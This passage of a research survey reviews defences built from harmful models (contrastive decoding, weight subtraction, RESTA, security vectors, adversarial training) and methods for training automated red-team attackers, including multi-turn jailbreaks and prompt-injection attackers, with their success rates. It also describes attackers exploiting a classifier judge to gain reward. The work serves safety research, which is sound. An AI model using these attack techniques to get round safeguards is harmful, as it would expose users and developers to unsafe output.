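| Reward guidance | 6.6% | 56.2 | 61 |
| Contrast with the uncensored copy | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Introspection | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |
| Contrast from the first alarm to the end | 3.5% | 45.4 | 40 |

Contrast was clearly safer than resampling or reward guidance. But introspection was just as safe as contrast, gave better answers, and didn't need a second chat model. The waiting times are almost equal, but they are measured in tokens rather than seconds, so they exclude the computation needed to run the uncensored copy.

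The harmful model's strongest result is in the last row, where the software rewrites once and then keeps the contrast on for the rest of the reply without further checks. This gave fewer harmful replies than introspection and a shorter wait, but considerably reduced quality. With a larger buffer, introspection produced even fewer harmful replies, about 1% when users waited for about 120 tokens.

For all of these safety figures, the guard that triggers the rewriting also classifies the final replies as harmful or safe, so the system gets several attempts to pass the test used to score it. Harmful replies that the guard misses are neither corrected nor counted. The comparison between rewriting methods is more reliable than the absolute rates, except for reward guidance, which optimises the guard's score directly and still came third.

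### One model under two prompts

The easiest way to get a harmful model is to prompt an ordinary one to behave badly. ROSE, a method from 2024, runs the same model twice at each step, once with a normal or safety-minded prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt that encourages harmful answers. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the reverse prompt makes more likely. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, from the same year, uses two opposing prompts that are tuned on examples rather than written by hand. Neither method changes the chat model's weights, so neither creates a separate harmful model that could be stolen.

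In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ROSE with simpler defences. The safety prompt in the table is a standard instruction written for Llama 2. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers to push it towards refusal. GCG and AutoDAN are automated jailbreaks, and their columns show how often each one avoided a refusal. The final column is the MT-Bench score out of 10.

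| Model and defence | Refuses plain harmful requests | GCG succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 67.5% | 78% | 76% | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, safety prompt | 90% | 10% | 61% | 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B, activation steering | 75% | 39% | 10.5% | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ROSE | 82.5% | 18% | 25.5% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 90.5% | 58% | 71% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety prompt | 97.5% | 5.5% | 52.5% | 7.9 |
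| Llama-3.1-8B, activation steering | 85.5% | 49.5% | 77% | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROSE | 83% | 14% | 21.5% | 7.8 |

ROSE resisted the GCG and AutoDAN jailbreaks fairly well on both Llama and Mistral. The safety prompt was better against GCG but much worse against AutoDAN, while activation steering helped Mistral against AutoDAN but didn't help Llama. ROSE also caused less over-refusal on Mistral, which refused 12% of harmless questions with ROSE, 23% with the safety prompt and 9% with neither.

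Surprisingly, ROSE made Llama 3.1 refuse fewer plain harmful requests. The drop was larger for the version with 70 billion weights, whose refusals fell from 88% to 70%. Si and colleagues suspect that it is hard to get unsafe answers out of Llama 3. If so, the model may go on refusing under the reverse prompt, which would make it a poor anti-expert because the subtraction then penalises the words of a refusal. They identify refusals by searching for set phrases, so some of the extra non-refusals may be harmless, but their explanation fits how the method works.

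ROSE was also the slowest method tested. On Llama 2, an average reply took 19.3 seconds with ROSE and 8.6 without it. ROSE also hurt some other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 45% to 29%, although the safety prompt lowered it just as far.

Self-CD uses two prompts for the opposite purpose, to make the model refuse less. It compares the model's scores with and without a prompt that stresses safety, treats the difference as a tendency to refuse, and subtracts it. Qi and colleagues found that on Llama 3 this cut refusals of harmless questions from 33% to 20%, but also cut refusals of malicious requests from 99% to 92%. Replies took about twice as long, and average scores for general usefulness fell from 4.43 to 3.88 out of 5.

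Qi and colleagues' own method, AdaCD, decides at each early token whether to add or subtract the tendency to refuse. It gets this tendency from a prompt that only asks the model to refuse. If the model's top choice of token is the same with and without that prompt, and the model is almost as confident without it, AdaCD strengthens refusal. Otherwise, AdaCD weakens refusal. Averaged over Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, AdaCD cut over-refusal from 30% to 19% and left refusals of malicious requests at about 99.5%. Replies took at most 5% longer, because AdaCD steers only the first few tokens.

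This rule amplifies what the model was already about to do, which is a problem under a jailbreak. If the attack has already made "Sure" the model's first choice, the two versions disagree and the software weakens refusal further. Qi and colleagues' main tests would not have revealed this failure, because they used plain malicious requests, which the models already refused more than 99% of the time.

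Contrast can also work without an unsafe variant. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests that are safe or dangerous depending on a picture, such as when someone beside a cliff asks how to run faster. They subtracted the scores the model gave with a blurred, noisy version of the picture from those it gave with the real one, which put more weight on what the real picture showed. With this step alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B handled 29% of unsafe scenes correctly in MSSBench's tests of a physical assistant, up from 15%. On MOSSBench, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.0% to 3.8%. But in ordinary chat it still missed about 90% of unsafe scenes, so the full method adds a separate model to judge whether each scene is safe.

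### When a trained harmful model earns its place

None of these studies compares a trained harmful model with a hostile prompt on the same chat model while holding everything else constant. CARE combines the two, and Huang and colleagues suggest replacing their trained models with prompts but leave this for future work. The evidence for training a harmful model instead of prompting is therefore indirect.

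That evidence suggests that training an unsafe variant could be worthwhile in two situations. The first is when the chat model resists the hostile prompt, as Llama 3.1 seems to have done with ROSE. Fine-tuning can remove refusals that a prompt leaves in place, so a trained copy would provide a real contrast. The second is when the chat model is large. ROSE runs the whole model twice for every token, whereas SafeAligner worked with helpers one-fourteenth the size of the model they protected. Using such small helpers is possible only if the chat model's family includes a small model with the same vocabulary.

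Even then, a developer may not need to train a new model. An ordinary model without safety training may provide enough contrast, and Hu and colleagues downloaded their uncensored copy. For repairing bad replies, introspection worked as well as using that copy in CARE's main comparison.

Methods that work on the model's internal activity offer another substitute, with mixed results so far. Qi and colleagues tested one that removes a pattern linked to false refusals. On Llama 3, it cut over-refusal from 33% to 22% with almost no delay, but refusals of malicious requests also fell, from 99% to 96%. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that chat models still show internal signs of recognising harm while a successful jailbreak is making them write harmful text. Its defence uses those signs to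 catch unsafe text early, whereas CARE uses a separate guard for this.

On present evidence, a developer has a reason to train a harmful model for contrast only after a safety prompt, introspection and a hostile prompt have all proved inadequate on the model in question. The improvement from contrast would also have to justify the risk of keeping a harmful model. Most of the tests above used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and none used one with more than 70 billion, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

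No known report describes a major developer using contrast with a harmful model in a product. CARE comes closest because several of its authors work on Alibaba's Qwen team, but it reports only experiments.

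## Can a harmful model improve another model's weights?

Steering with an anti-expert requires running a harmful model for as long as people use the product. Several other methods use a harmful model only during development, to change the weights of the model that people will use. The finished model then runs alone, at its normal speed.

### Subtracting a toxic model's weights

The simplest of these methods is task-vector negation, from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). The developer fine-tunes a copy of a model on toxic text, records how far each weight moved, and moves the original weights the opposite way:

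$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, the bracket is the task vector, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a model had only two weights, 0.50 and −0.20, and toxic training changed them to 0.80 and −0.25. The task vector is then (0.30, −0.05). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new weights are 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 and −0.20 + 0.025 = −0.175. The first weight moves further because toxic training changed it more.

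This can work because a small change to a model's weights affects its output roughly in proportion, so the opposite change has roughly the opposite effect. This may not hold for larger changes.

Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large, using online comments rated highly toxic. The table gives the share of 1,000 outputs that an automated scorer classified as toxic, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The toxic shares are far below those in the DExperts tests, which counted an opening as toxic if any of its 25 continuations was toxic.

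| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic copy | 57% | 16.6 |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to predict toxic text badly | 0% | over 10 billion |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

The random change had no effect, so the direction of the subtraction matters. Training the model to be worse at predicting toxic text removed the toxicity only by destroying the model. Subtraction produced fewer toxic outputs than training on clean comments (8 against 18), but these counts are too small to be confident about the difference.

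Later tests on larger models were less encouraging. When Lu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.14, perplexity was 26 on OPT-6.7B, 73 on Llama-2-7B and 276 on Falcon-7B, so weight subtraction, like an anti-expert, needs retuning for each model. They then looked for the setting that reduced toxicity most without harming fluency too much. On Llama-2, 58% of openings had a toxic continuation at that setting, the same share as before subtraction.

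### Why subtraction also removes useful skills

Toxic comments are mostly ordinary language, so training on them also changes weights that the model uses for grammar, facts and reasoning. Subtracting the whole task vector disturbs those weights too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested plain subtraction on Llama-2-7B. The model's toxicity score fell from 51 to 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 79 to 73 on ToxiGen, a collection of subtler hateful text. Its average score on four tests of maths, reasoning, knowledge and multilingual question answering also fell, from 35.9 to 31.5, with the largest drop in reasoning.

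Their remedy was to work out which part of the change was specific to toxicity. They compared the toxic task vector with those of seven other fine-tuned versions of Llama-2, trained on unrelated material such as physics texts and general instructions. Directions in which all the models had changed probably reflect general effects of fine-tuning, so they removed these before subtracting:

$$\tau_{\text{unique}} = \tau_{\text{toxic}} - P\,\tau_{\text{toxic}}$$

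$\tau_{\text{toxic}}$ is the toxic task vector, and $P$ picks out the part of it that lies along the shared directions. Subtracting only the remainder cut the toxicity scores to 32 on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the average on the ability tests stayed above 34. The seven unrelated models play much the same role as the clean expert that cancelled out the style of online comments in DExperts. The variety of models matters, because abilities declined most when Damirchi and colleagues used only two of them for comparison.

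### Repairing a chat model after fine-tuning

Chat models often lose some of their safety training when a customer fine-tunes them, even on harmless data. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a repair called RESTA:

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}})$$

The RESTA experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the aligned model and a copy of it fine-tuned to answer harmful questions as the unaligned model. Subtracting the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's gives a "safety vector", and $\gamma$ sets how much of it to add to the customer's model. Adding this vector is the same as subtracting the unaligned copy's task vector, so RESTA is task-vector negation applied to a third model.

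Stripping the safety training from a finished chat model leaves most of its helpfulness in place, so the difference between the two copies is mostly about safety. A developer could instead compare the chat model with the model it was made from, before any safety training, but that difference would also include helpfulness because chat training teaches the two together. *LSSF* (2026), which describes a later method of the same kind, points out that breaking safety training also takes far less data than building it.

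Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and maths. They did this once by training a small add-on to the model and once by training all its weights. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over three sets of harmful questions.

| | Small add-on | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 1.5% |
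| After fine-tuning | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| After RESTA | 5.1% | 1.5% |

For each type of fine-tuning, a single safety vector worked across all five datasets. Performance on the customer's task fell by about 2.4% with the add-on and 0.5% with full training. The 5.1% figure depends on an extra step that randomly discards 30% of the fine-tuning changes and enlarges the rest. Without that step, the figure is about 6.2%.

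RESTA's safety vector was built from harmful examples in English, and the repair was weaker in other languages. After add-on training, RESTA cut harmful answers from 54% to 27% in Vietnamese and from 55% to 38% in Chinese. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) found that RESTA also did less for models whose safety had collapsed. *LSSF* is designed to be more precise, adding only the few directions that carry most of the safety vector.

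### Turning the contrast into training text

Subtracting weights works only between models with the same architecture, because each weight needs a counterpart. Lu and colleagues' UniDetox avoids this limit by turning the contrast between an ordinary and a toxic GPT-2 XL into 640 training passages.

For GPT-2 XL itself, training on these passages is close to task-vector negation. UniDetox favours passages with a high score. The score of a passage $x$ is the difference between its log-probabilities under the ordinary and toxic models, and for small changes in the weights it is approximately:

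$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x) \approx -\tau_{\text{toxic}} \cdot \nabla_{\theta} \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The last term, $\nabla_{\theta} \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$, is the direction in which training on the passage pushes the model's weights. A high score means this push points away from the toxic copy. The argument concerns GPT-2's weights, so it doesn't explain why the passages also work on other models. The evidence that they do comes from experiments.

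The table gives the share of openings with a toxic continuation. These figures come from the scorer Perspective, so they differ from the earlier UniDetox results, which came from another scorer, Detoxify. "Gentle" and "strong" refer to the size of the training steps.

| Treatment | GPT-2 XL | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Weight subtraction | 37% | 44% | 37% | 42% |
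| Anti-expert at every token | 37% | 44% | 11% | 26% |
| Ordinary GPT-2 text, gentle | 36% | 48% | 33% | 42% |
| UniDetox text, gentle | 30% | 37% | 20% | 35% |
| UniDetox text, strong | 25% | 13% | 17% | 14% |

The passages clearly transfer to other models, and strong training on them gave the best result on every model except Falcon. The fairest test of the toxic model's contribution compares gentle training on the UniDetox passages with gentle training on ordinary text. The UniDetox passages were better by 6 to 13 percentage points, though with Detoxify as the scorer, the advantage was only 4 points on Falcon and 2 on Llama-2. The comparison is imperfect because the amount of training also differed between the two kinds of text, and Lu and colleagues did not try strong training on ordinary text.

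Training on the passages may also affect more than a model's toxicity. A political-bias classifier rated 45% of them left-leaning and 30% right-leaning, compared with 51% and 23% of ordinary GPT-2 text.

UniDetox saves work when a developer has several models to treat. Making the toxic GPT-2 XL took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, while making toxic versions of all four models, as the older methods require, took 23.5 hours. But it is a poor choice for chat models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, gentle training raised the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 39% to 44%, as scored by Detoxify. It also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 43% to 35%. Fine-tuning on raw GPT-2 text probably undid some of the chat training. Strong training reduced toxicity, but accuracy fell to 36%.

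### Harmful parts that exist only during training

A harmful component can also stop a model from learning harmful behaviour from its training data, as Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) showed with a chat model in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*. A model learns by correcting its errors, so its weights barely change when it trains on an example it already predicts well.

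Researchers trained a small set of removable weights, called security vectors, that make the model give harmful answers. With these switched on during fine-tuning, the model already predicts the harmful examples, so its main weights barely change in response to them. The model still makes errors on harmless examples and learns from those examples as usual. After training, the developer switches the security vectors off, and the model keeps the new skill but little of the harmful behavior.

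Without security vectors, 55% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful requests received the worst possible harm rating after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. With security vectors made from 100 other examples, the figure was 0%. The result was similar when the harmful examples were mixed with facts about invented people, and the protected model still learned every fact. The vectors also worked against data that contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model to obey every instruction.

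The protection weakened when fine-tuning took much larger steps than Zhou and colleagues had used to make the vectors, although the model remained far less harmful than an unprotected one. New vectors made with larger steps solved the problem. A more basic limit is that whoever runs the fine-tuning has to switch the vectors on, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own computers, but the company has to keep the harmful component for as long as it offers the service.

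In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) used a temporary harmful module for a different purpose, to help train a model whose internal activity during harmful answers is easy to tell apart from its activity during harmless ones. A chat model refuses most plainly harmful requests, so its activity on them shows little about a real failure. They therefore inserted a small module between two of the model's layers, trained it to bring about harmful answers, and retrained it from time to time as the model improved.

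On Llama 3 8B, attacks on the model's internal representation of the prompt succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 29% against earlier defences of this type. The success rate of one strong text-based attack fell from 14% to 0%. The module and a new training objective together produced these gains.

### Does early exposure make toxicity easier to remove?

All of these methods depend on being able to separate harm from everything else a model has learned. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is easier when a model has been trained on more toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on the same clean web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data.

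They then tried to detoxify the models. Steering here means activation steering, which shifts a model's activations away from an internal direction associated with toxicity. DPO is a common training method in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores on ToxiGen, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the model's error in predicting ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

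| Treatment | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of these treatments. Comparing the two models under strong steering exaggerates the benefit, because steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more. But the 4chan model with weak steering was both less toxic and better at prediction than the clean model with strong steering, so the benefit is not just a result of stronger steering.

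Li and colleagues suggest that a model which rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity along an internal direction shared with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity damages those ideas too. In a tiny artificial model, they found that a pattern overlapped less with other patterns as its share of the training data grew. Simple classifiers that read Olmo's internal activity also recognised toxic text more accurately when its training data included 4chan.

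The best amount was about 10%. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean one. Steering also gave the 4chan model slightly more protection against the GCG jailbreak, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. This is one experiment on a model with about a billion weights, so the 10% figure may not hold for larger ones. A developer who tried this would also have to keep a more toxic base model secure until it had been detoxified.

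### How well the gains survive later fine-tuning

In all these methods, the developer uses a harmful model or component to find how weights or internal activity change as a model turns harmful. The developer then reverses that change, blocks it, or trains the model to withstand it. Only the last approach is meant to defend against someone who later fine-tunes the finished model.

The main tests of weight subtraction, RESTA and UniDetox measured models immediately after treatment, so they don't show whether the improvement lasts. Other evidence suggests it may not. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training tends to bypass a model's harmful abilities without removing them, and in the RESTA experiments even harmless fine-tuning made Llama-2-7B-Chat much less safe. A company can reapply RESTA after each round of fine-tuning, but an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the weights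 has no reason to.

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, trained models specifically to resist such an attacker. The ideal defence would solve this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{A}\; L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))$$

$A$ is any fine-tuning that an attacker might carry out, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ increases with the altered model's preference for harmful answers over safe ones. The defender wants weights $\theta$ that preserve the model's general ability and for which even the worst attack does little harm. Solving this exactly would require running a complete attack before every small improvement to the defence, which would take far too much computing.

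AntiDote replaces the complete attack with a second neural network, which takes the defender's internal activity as input and outputs harmful changes to its weights. The two networks are trained in alternation. First the attacking network learns to make the defender prefer harmful answers, then the defender learns to prefer safe ones while the harmful changes are in place. The developer trains the defender's general ability separately, with the changes removed, and doesn't need the attacking network after training.

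Sanyal and colleagues then fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 27 billion weights, on data that was one-fifth harmful. The figures below are averages across the ten models.

| Defence before the attack | Unsafe answers after it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.6% |
| TAR, an earlier defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks | 29.0% |
| Booster, an earlier defence with no attacking network | 9.6% |
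| AntiDote | 7.4% |

AntiDote's protection held up well against this attack, but Booster already provided most of the improvement without a separate harmful network. Booster was also slightly better on one of the ten models, Aya Expanse 8B. In a further test that mixed harmful examples with maths problems, Booster left 6.5% of answers unsafe, compared with 8.8% for AntiDote. In both tests, four-fifths of the attack data was harmless. An attacker could use only harmful data and train for longer, which would be a harder test of either defence.

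## How is a model trained to attack other models?

Most trained attackers act as a hostile user would, writing text that makes the defender fail. AntiDote's attacking network instead changed the defender's weights directly.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the attacker writes an input, the defender answers, a judge scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights according to the score. The score, called the reward, is higher when the defender fails. The judge is usually a language model or a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, but it can be a short program that checks, for example, whether a reply contains a secret password.

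The learning algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to show the attacker a good attack. One common version compares attacks that share a goal:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attack $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attacks on that goal. Training makes an attack more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

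*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that used this formula to train a model to attack guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The attacker writes 12 attacks for each goal. If three succeed with a reward of 1 and nine fail with a reward of 0, $A_i$ is about 1.4 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. If all 12 get the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from that goal, so the judge gives partial credit when a reply partly achieves the goal.

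Most versions of this training penalise the attacker for drifting too far from the model it started as, which keeps its text readable. Many also start from a model modified to refuse less, because a safety-trained one may refuse to write attacks. The bank's researchers used a public copy of an OpenAI open-weight model with its refusals reduced.

### Half a million questions

The loop dates to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The attacker and defender were both Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. A prompt made the defender act as a chatbot, and a smaller version of Gopher judged whether its replies were offensive.

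The attacker model was useful even without training, because it found failures without anyone writing questions by hand. Given a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, it generated half a million, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word because the attacker kept generating variations of one hypothetical question that worked. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model made the questions more varied but less successful. At one setting, they were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human testers.

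Variety in the attacks matters because a developer who trains a defender on thousands of versions of one question may fix only one weakness. It also matters in testing, because if an attacker that uses only one kind of attack finds no failures, the defender may still be vulnerable to other kinds.

### Why attackers settle on one trick

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to raise its average reward, which is highest when the attacker uses its most reliable trick every time. If trick A works 90% of the time and trick B works 60% of the time, every attempt with B lowers the average. Even if the two tricks worked equally well, the reward would not encourage the attacker to keep using both.

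One remedy is a novelty bonus, which makes an attack worth less the more it resembles earlier ones. A simple version is:

$$\text{reward} = \text{success} - 0.5 \times \text{average similarity to past attacks}$$

Suppose two attacks using the same trick have a similarity of 1, and two using different tricks have a similarity of 0.2. The expected rewards are then:

| | No bonus | After using only A | After using A seven times in eight |
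|---|---|---|---|
| Trick A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Trick B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

After the attacker has used only A, another attempt with A earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while B earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the attacker has an incentive to try B. The two rewards are equal once B makes up an eighth of past attacks, so the attacker keeps using both tricks but uses A, the better one, more often.

If the bonus is too large, the attacker does best by asking questions that never work. For example, if the weight were 2 instead of 0.5 and past attacks were split evenly between the tricks, trick A would earn −0.3 and trick B −0.6, while a harmless question unlike either would earn 0.

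In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker model novelty bonuses for new wording and new meaning, plus a reward for randomness. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it found more failures, and more varied ones, than an attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning. Making the attacker choose its words more randomly, without the novelty bonuses, added much less variety. They warn that developers may need to retune the size of the bonuses for each model or task.

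In their best-known result, an attacker model with 137 million weights found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model about 50 times its size. That number is probably too high, because the replies they published as examples look mostly harmless. For example, the classifier gave a 94% chance of toxicity to a reply that treated the user as a language model and said that becoming a doctor was not a realistic option.

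According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), novelty bonuses based on past attacks encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on. A likely reason is that a few new attacks barely change the average over a long history of attacks.

### Giving the attacker a goal

Another way to get variety is to tell the attacker what to aim for. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), a language model first wrote a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. The attacker then learned to achieve whichever goal it was given.

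This made it possible to train attackers for prompt injection, where no single judge can recognise every failure. For example, advice to exercise is a good reply to a health question, but a failure if the user asked for a summary of a web page and the advice came from an instruction hidden in the page.

Attacks with different goals can still share a style, so the attacker also made several attempts in a row at each goal. It saw its earlier attempts and received a higher reward if the new one differed from them in style. To compare only style, the software represented each attack as a list of numbers and removed the part that reflected the attack's goal.

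Beutel and colleagues multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. In the example above, a large added bonus made a useless but original question the best choice. With multiplication, that question gets almost no reward because its success score is close to zero.

The table shows attacks by a model the size of GPT-3.5 on GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger OpenAI model. An attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as unsafe. Higher variety figures are better. The results for each trained attacker are averages of three runs.

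| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Generated goals balanced success and variety much better than plain reinforcement learning, which produced attacks that almost always succeeded but were nearly identical. The comparison with the curiosity bonus is less certain, because that method's success rate varied widely between runs.

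However, the moderation classifier counted any unsafe reply as a success, even if it was not the one the attacker was supposed to get. Judged by the assigned goals, the attacker trained on single attempts succeeded only 15% of the time, and those trained on several attempts succeeded 3% of the time. Half of the success reward came from the classifier, and the attackers had learned to earn that half but largely not the other.

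In the prompt-injection test, the success reward depended entirely on the question specific to each goal, so the attacker couldn't take this shortcut. On goals held back from training, trained attackers had success rates between 32% and 42%, compared with 2% for a prompted attacker.

Those held-back goals were of the same general kinds as the training goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) set a harder test, using types of goal that were absent from training and rare in content-safety datasets. A large model took a plain description of each goal and wrote specific examples, possible disguises for the request, and a marking scheme for the judge. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary safety-trained model, as the attacker, so it is not essential to start from a model with its safety training removed.

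The attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals but scored lower on the validation tests, so a developer choosing by those tests would have picked the version that did worse on unfamiliar goals. Success on some unfamiliar goals also peaked early and then fell, which suggests that longer training made the attacker too specialised. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, which may account for some of the gap between 85% and 29%.

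### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

All of these attackers send a single message, whereas a person trying to get round a refusal would usually reply to it. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called DialTree to continue the conversation in this way for as many as five turns.

At each turn, DialTree writes four possible messages, sends each one to the defender, and continues from the replies. Because the number of possible conversations grows very quickly, the software drops branches that stray from the goal or break the required format, and limits how many it keeps after each turn. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if any reply in it is judged harmful, and 0 otherwise.

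In a smaller version of the experiment, average success on three models fell from 76% to 51% when bad branches were not discarded. Branching itself added about 10 percentage points over training on separate conversations.

DialTree's attacker had 8 billion weights and trained against a Llama model with only 1 billion. Guo and colleagues then tested it on 12 other models, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4o, a different judge from the one used in training, gave a reply the highest harm rating. On average, DialTree succeeded on 81.5% of 200 harmful goals, compared with 37% for the best earlier method. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded 71% of the time, while no earlier method had exceeded 26%. These models date from 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about models of late 2026, but they show that an attacker can learn on a small, weak model and succeed against much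 stronger ones.

Much of the attackers' success came from continuing the conversation after the first turn. The share of conversations with a fully harmful reply rose from 26% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then levelled off. Attackers trained on seven-turn conversations did slightly worse than those trained on five-turn ones, perhaps because a single reward at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which message worked.

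### Training attacker and defender together

In the experiments so far, the attacker learned against a fixed defender. In self-play, both learn at once. When the attacker finds a trick that works, the defender learns to resist it, so the trick stops earning rewards. The attacker then has to look for another, even without a novelty bonus.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that uses one model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to be harder to handle. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without access to the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

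The defender gains points for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests, and answering harmless requests. Harmless requests are included so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker gains the points the defender loses, plus extra points for keeping the original intent of each request.

The theory behind this is a two-player game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

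The attacker follows policy $\pi_A$ to write a request $y_A$, and the defender follows policy $\pi_D$ to write an answer $y_D$. The judge's score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. The defender tries to raise the average score, and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender answers every request safely. If it answered even one request unsafely, the attacker could send only that request and bring the score down to −1, so the equilibrium score would have to be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so this would not be an equilibrium.

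The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the judge is right about every answer and that the attacker can send any request. The paper also notes that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

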